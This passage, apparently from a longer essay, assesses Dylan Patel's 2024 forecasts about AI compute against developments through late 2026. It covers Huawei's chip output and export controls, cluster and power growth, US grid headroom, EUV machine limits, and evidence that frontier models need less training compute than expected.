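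The campus also casts doubt on Patel's guess of six months. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. By August 2026, almost three years after work began, the site had 170 MW of IT power, about a sixth of a gigawatt. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. This doesn't prove that China couldn't build faster in an emergency, because Huawei had little reason to finish buildings before it had chips to put in them. One building that was nearly complete in February 2025 did not start running until May 2026.

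Horinger also could not have trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model by 2026. Its chips would need about 11 months at 40% utilisation and the speed SemiAnalysis gives for the 910C, and about three-quarters of the site's computing capacity has been running only since March 2026. Actual utilisation would probably be lower. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. This may be improving. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

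DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates will be produced in 2026. Each chip is roughly half as fast as an H100, so the finished cluster would have about as much computing capacity as Horinger has today.

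### What Patel said in 2026

Patel discussed China again in two interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in 2026. In the first, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he said all of China's 7-nanometre production still depended on ASML machines. He expected that by 2030 China would be making its own older-generation lithography machines and would have working EUV machines, but not many. He thought American labs were pulling ahead because they were adding computing capacity much faster, but that China could build a complete chip industry of its own and catch up if AI took long enough to reach transformative abilities.

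Later in the year, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel put China's share of new AI computing capacity at less than 10%, compared with 30% to 35% in 2022. He expected the world to add about 30 GW in 2026, so China would add less than 3 GW. OpenAI and Anthropic had each started the year with about 2 GW or less, and he expected each to have more than 5 GW by the end. By these figures, each lab would add more capacity in 2026 than all of China, so China could not have kept up with either even by centralising all its new chips.

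In 2024 Patel bet that China would centralise sooner than the West if AI proved important enough. Two years later, centralisation was happening in America instead. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the world's new computing capacity by the end of 2027, while most leading Chinese labs had only 100 to 200 MW each.

Patel also said the gap might matter less than it appears, because even a lab with several gigawatts used less than 200 MW for its largest single training run. Much of the rest went to experiments and serving customers. He thought this helped explain why Chinese models were not far behind. In 2024 he had compared the two countries mainly by the largest model each could train. By that measure, a Chinese lab with 200 MW looks competitive, although its chips do less computation per watt and it has far less capacity left for research.

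Patel still expected Chinese production to rise sharply from 2028. He thought it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 GW in 2029, although its weaker chips might make that equivalent to only 20 GW of American chips.

### The export-control debate

The host of the later interview called export controls a notable success. Patel partly agreed, but said American investors had also been more willing to take risks on AI companies. SemiAnalysis had already supported the controls in 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that "export controls are working" and called for stricter ones, including sanctions on CXMT and closer cooperation with South Korea to keep HBM out of China.

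Their production figures spread widely. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* repeated the estimates of Ascend output and the warning about stockpiled dies. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' estimates of CXMT's capacity to forecast that, if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) summarize that work in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and conclude that export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

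Supporters of controls can also draw on Patel's view of Chinese power. If China has spare electricity and lacks only chips, each chip it imports is more useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against allowing exports of the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip. It estimates that importing three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028, and let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

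Others use China's power supply to argue that the American lead is fragile. In TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from looser export controls, warns about China's fast construction and strong energy infrastructure. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it mastered EUV while America ran short of power. In November 2026, Yew and Wen (2026) suggested in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. But China also needs enough chips to use that electricity, and Huawei can't yet meet domestic demand. In September 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*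 that the company had paused its plans to sell AI chips abroad.

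## Did electricity turn out to be the limit?

Most of Patel's forecasts for the size of AI data centres had come true by late 2026, so the shortage of ready sites he described in 2024 did not stop the largest data centres from growing. By March 2026 he was saying that the US could scale up its electricity supply and that chips were the main bottleneck again.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
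|---|---|
| Largest cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 2024 | xAI was running that many by October 2024 |
| 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs in 2025, possibly over several sites | One campus had about 670,000 AI chips by September 2026 |
| One site reaches a gigawatt in 2026 | The same campus had 1.29 GW of IT load |
| World data centres need 96 GW of critical IT power in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023 | About 80 GW, plus whatever opened in 2025 |
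| 10³⁰ FLOP for one model by 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |

xAI started the campus in an old Memphis factory that now belongs to SpaceX. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the campus's size, which work out to about 1,925 watts per chip, close to the 2,000 watts that Patel had predicted for Nvidia's next generation. Patel also expected one cluster to match a million H100s by the end of 2025. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.2 million in late 2026, so his prediction may have been some months early for a single site.

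The world total is harder to check. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the world's data centre capacity up to 2024 at roughly 50 GW, and Patel expected about another 30 GW in 2026. The forecast of 96 GW is right if about 16 GW opened in 2025, which is plausible. But these numbers all come from SemiAnalysis, so they show that the firm has been consistent but don't independently confirm the total.

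### Is 10³⁰ FLOP possible by 2029?

Patel said that 10³⁰ FLOP was "very possible" in 2028 or 2029. The host called this six orders of magnitude more than GPT-4, then 100,000 times as much, which is five orders of magnitude, and Patel agreed. By SemiAnalysis' own estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the increase would be about 47,000 times.

The 100,000-GPU cluster of 2024 could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days on 150 MW. Scaling that up gives the power needed for 10³⁰:

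- 100 days on H100s: about 250 GW, or half of what the United States generates on average
- a full year on H100s: about 68 GW
- a full year on chips that do four times as much work per watt: about 17 GW

A fourfold gain in performance per watt over two GPU generations is optimistic but possible. Patel expected the generation after the H100 to be two to three times as fast while using about 1.4 times the power, which would make it 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast per watt. Two such generations would multiply performance per watt by 2 to 4.4.

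Patel said the figure would cover all the computation that goes into a model, including generating its training data and refining it afterwards, rather than one enormous run. He added that "pre-training flops will be irrelevant". In March 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 10 GW by the end of 2027, so a lab could plausibly have 17 GW in 2029. But to reach 10³⁰, it would have to use all its chips on one model for a year, leaving none to serve customers.

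No single site now planned comes close to the capacity needed for a training run of 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one OpenAI campus will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028, more than four times as many as Colossus 2. At the utilisation SemiAnalysis assumed in 2024, the campus would need about nine years to perform that many operations. Training in number formats smaller than eight bits could shorten that time, and Patel says Nvidia has designed its Rubin chips mainly for four-bit and six-bit formats.

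### Power without the grid

Builders avoided relying on the grid mainly by generating their own electricity. The generators outside xAI's factory looked like an emergency measure in 2024, but other companies have since made on-site generation standard practice. Builders also kept converting cryptocurrency mines and spreading capacity across linked sites, as Patel had described in 2024.

The obvious machine for the job is a combined-cycle gas turbine, which uses its own waste heat to generate more electricity. Only three companies make large ones, and according to Patel they can produce about 60 GW of turbines a year between them. Elon Musk had told the host that orders for one turbine part stretched beyond 2030. Patel answered that a data centre can use something less efficient, and listed converted aircraft engines, truck-type piston engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries.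 Nebius, a cloud company, was using ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of data centre orders.

This works because electricity is a small part of the total cost. Combined-cycle plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt to build, and Patel thought buyers could pay as much as $3,500. That would add $2 billion for a gigawatt, compared with about $50 billion for the whole data centre and its chips. He estimated that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50. This is consistent with the June 2024 figures, in which 1.4 kilowatts per H100 at $0.078 per kilowatt-hour comes to about 11 cents an hour.

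Most of this private power will come from fossil fuels. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, and estimates that renewables will provide less than 20% of the energy from current proposals by 2032. It calculates that Anthropic alone could be responsible for 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. But developers will not build all of these plants. SemiAnalysis says only a few of the announced campuses above 5 GW show signs of real development.

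xAI's generators also caused a dispute in Memphis. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it would sue the company for running as many as 35 gas turbines without air-pollution permits. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. The county health department approved a permit for 15 of them that July.

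In 2024 Patel said xAI's generators were not very polluting "in the scheme of things". The complaint was about local air quality, though he may have been right about the generators' share of national emissions. By 2026 he was treating permits as a real obstacle. He thought Musk would have chosen Texas if he could start again, because of the regulatory trouble in Memphis, where xAI ended up building a power plant across the state border.

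Local resistance has grown since then but has not stopped most of the largest projects. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, published in November 2026, reports that opposition is surging but many very large sites are still going ahead.

### How short is the American grid?

SemiAnalysis now thinks the national grid is in worse shape than Patel suggested in 2024. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (June 2026) modelled grid headroom, which is the reliable generating capacity left after peak demand and the required safety reserve. They found that headroom was already close to zero and would turn negative by 2027.

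Their calculation starts from 40,000 power-generating assets and counts only the capacity grid operators can rely on when demand is highest. A solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output, because demand may peak after sunset. By this measure, the United States is adding barely 15 GW a year, rising to a little over 20 GW by 2030. They expect American data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, and factories and other customers also need some of the new supply. Spare capacity has covered the difference so far, but it is running out.

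Even where the electricity exists, delivering it on time is a problem. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW by 2027 and later postpones it to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The developer may already have committed billions of dollars, often with no right to compensation.

They conclude that well over half of the new American data centres from 2028 onwards will generate their own power. Patel had given a more cautious forecast in March, of about half the capacity added by the end of the decade. They also report that the shortage of turbines "proved far easier than many had feared" to overcome. A grid with no spare capacity limits AI only if companies can't get electricity another way, and so far the large companies have been able to.

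The grid may also have more room than the headroom figure implies. It must be large enough for the hottest few hours of the year, and much of its capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Patel argued that batteries, or plants that run only at peak times, could cover those hours and free 20% of the grid for data centres, or about 200 GW. This could be true even if headroom is negative, because headroom describes only the worst hours. Patel admitted that the regulation would not be easy, and nobody has yet freed capacity this way on anything like that scale.

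### How much will open in 2027?

In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW of data centre capacity in 2027. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, had recently said on the *All-In* podcast that a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW was too high. He had a hunch that only about 25 GW would be built.

SemiAnalysis has the better evidence. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published images of 40 campuses, totalling more than 24 GW, that are due to open in 2027. Most were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. For Gerstner to be right, either these campuses would have to run late or almost none of the several hundred other sites at an advanced stage could open in time. Ontiveros and colleagues also counted just under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases signed so far in 2026.

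A building with cooling units outside still needs power and chips before it can work as a data centre. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list labour problems, late deliveries and difficulty raising money among the obstacles. They say their forecast already allows for delays, such as the one they flagged in April at an Oracle site in New Mexico. Gerstner's number may be a hunch, but outsiders can't examine how the forecast was adjusted for delays.

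### Memory and EUV machines

If more than 50 GW of data centres do open in 2027, they will need chips. In March Patel argued that chips would be harder to supply than electricity because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one. Amazon had finished some data centres in eight months. Chipmakers could also no longer grow easily by taking capacity away from phones and computers. Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker.

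Memory was the most immediate problem. Memory makers had lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so Patel expected no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, models that handle longer texts need more memory for each user. He estimated that the largest technology companies would spend about 30% of their 2026 capital budgets on memory. Its price had already tripled, so he expected phone makers to produce fewer cheap phones.

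He thought the limit in 2028 or 2029 would be ASML's EUV lithography machines. His estimate of how many a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires goes as follows:

- 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, each exposed 20 times by an EUV machine, need 1.1 million exposures.
- Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
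- A gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and might reach 100 by 2030. Patel expected about 700 to be in use by then, including those already installed, which would be enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the $50 billion cost of the data centre that depends on them. But ASML can't expand quickly, because its suppliers make parts such as mirrors in small numbers with highly specialised staff.

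The 200 GW is a ceiling, and Patel did not show that power supply could match it. He said the alternatives to large turbines would together supply hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade, but that is a total over several years, while the chip figure is for a single year. Cooling and electrical losses would add another 20% to 30% to the power required. Labour, which Patel called a "humongous constraint", could also fall short. The host noted that OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. At the same rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. Patel expected companies to reduce that number by assembling large sections of data centres in Asian factories.

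SemiAnalysis has not been entirely consistent about when the bottleneck moves from power to chips. In October 2024 Patel expected chip factories to become a constraint in 2026 or 2027. In March 2026 he said that chips were the biggest bottleneck "right now". In October Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote only that memory and processors might become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, which implies that data centres and power still were. The two shortages probably overlap, and which one a company notices depends on whether it has already secured sites or chips.

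### Do better models need bigger clusters?

The 2024 argument assumed that better models would need ever larger training runs. Anthropic published evidence against this in December 2026. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

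That is less than a sixth of what SemiAnalysis' 100,000-GPU cluster could do in 100 days. The cluster could finish such a run in 17 days, or a lab could do it in 100 days with about 17,000 H100s and 25 MW. The run would probably need more chips and power than that, since the later stages of training tend to use chips less efficiently. Even several times 25 MW would have been much easier to find in 2024 than power for the gigawatt sites companies were planning.

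The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the models. On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also credit giant sites such as Abilene with producing leading models, including GPT-6. The best models may therefore still need large clusters, though many very good ones do not.

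Much of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) improved considerably with almost no change in pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because the companies measure loss on different data, but this problem doesn't affect the comparison among the three Sonnets.

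Patel had described the same change from the labs' side in March. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling at least tenfold a year, so labs did best to use most of their computing power for research. They also preferred smaller models, which finish reinforcement learning sooner and can then help build the next model.

Labs need gigawatts anyway, largely to serve customers. Patel estimated that if Anthropic's revenue grew by $60 billion over the rest of 2026, serving the new customers would take about $40 billion of computing. At $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt, that is about 4 GW. He said Anthropic was already so short of capacity that Claude had become unreliable and the company was missing out on growth. A shortage of power or chips therefore holds labs back mainly by limiting how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run. Unlike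 a single training run, that work can be split among many sites, so a lab can use smaller amounts of power wherever it finds them.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research. But McCandlish thought progress could speed up without much larger training runs, because AI systems were taking over more of the work on algorithms. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. backslashN worried that international agreements might fail for the same reason, since many proposals rely on monitoring large clusters. A 25 MW data centre is harder to identify by satellite than a gigawatt campus because it looks like many others.
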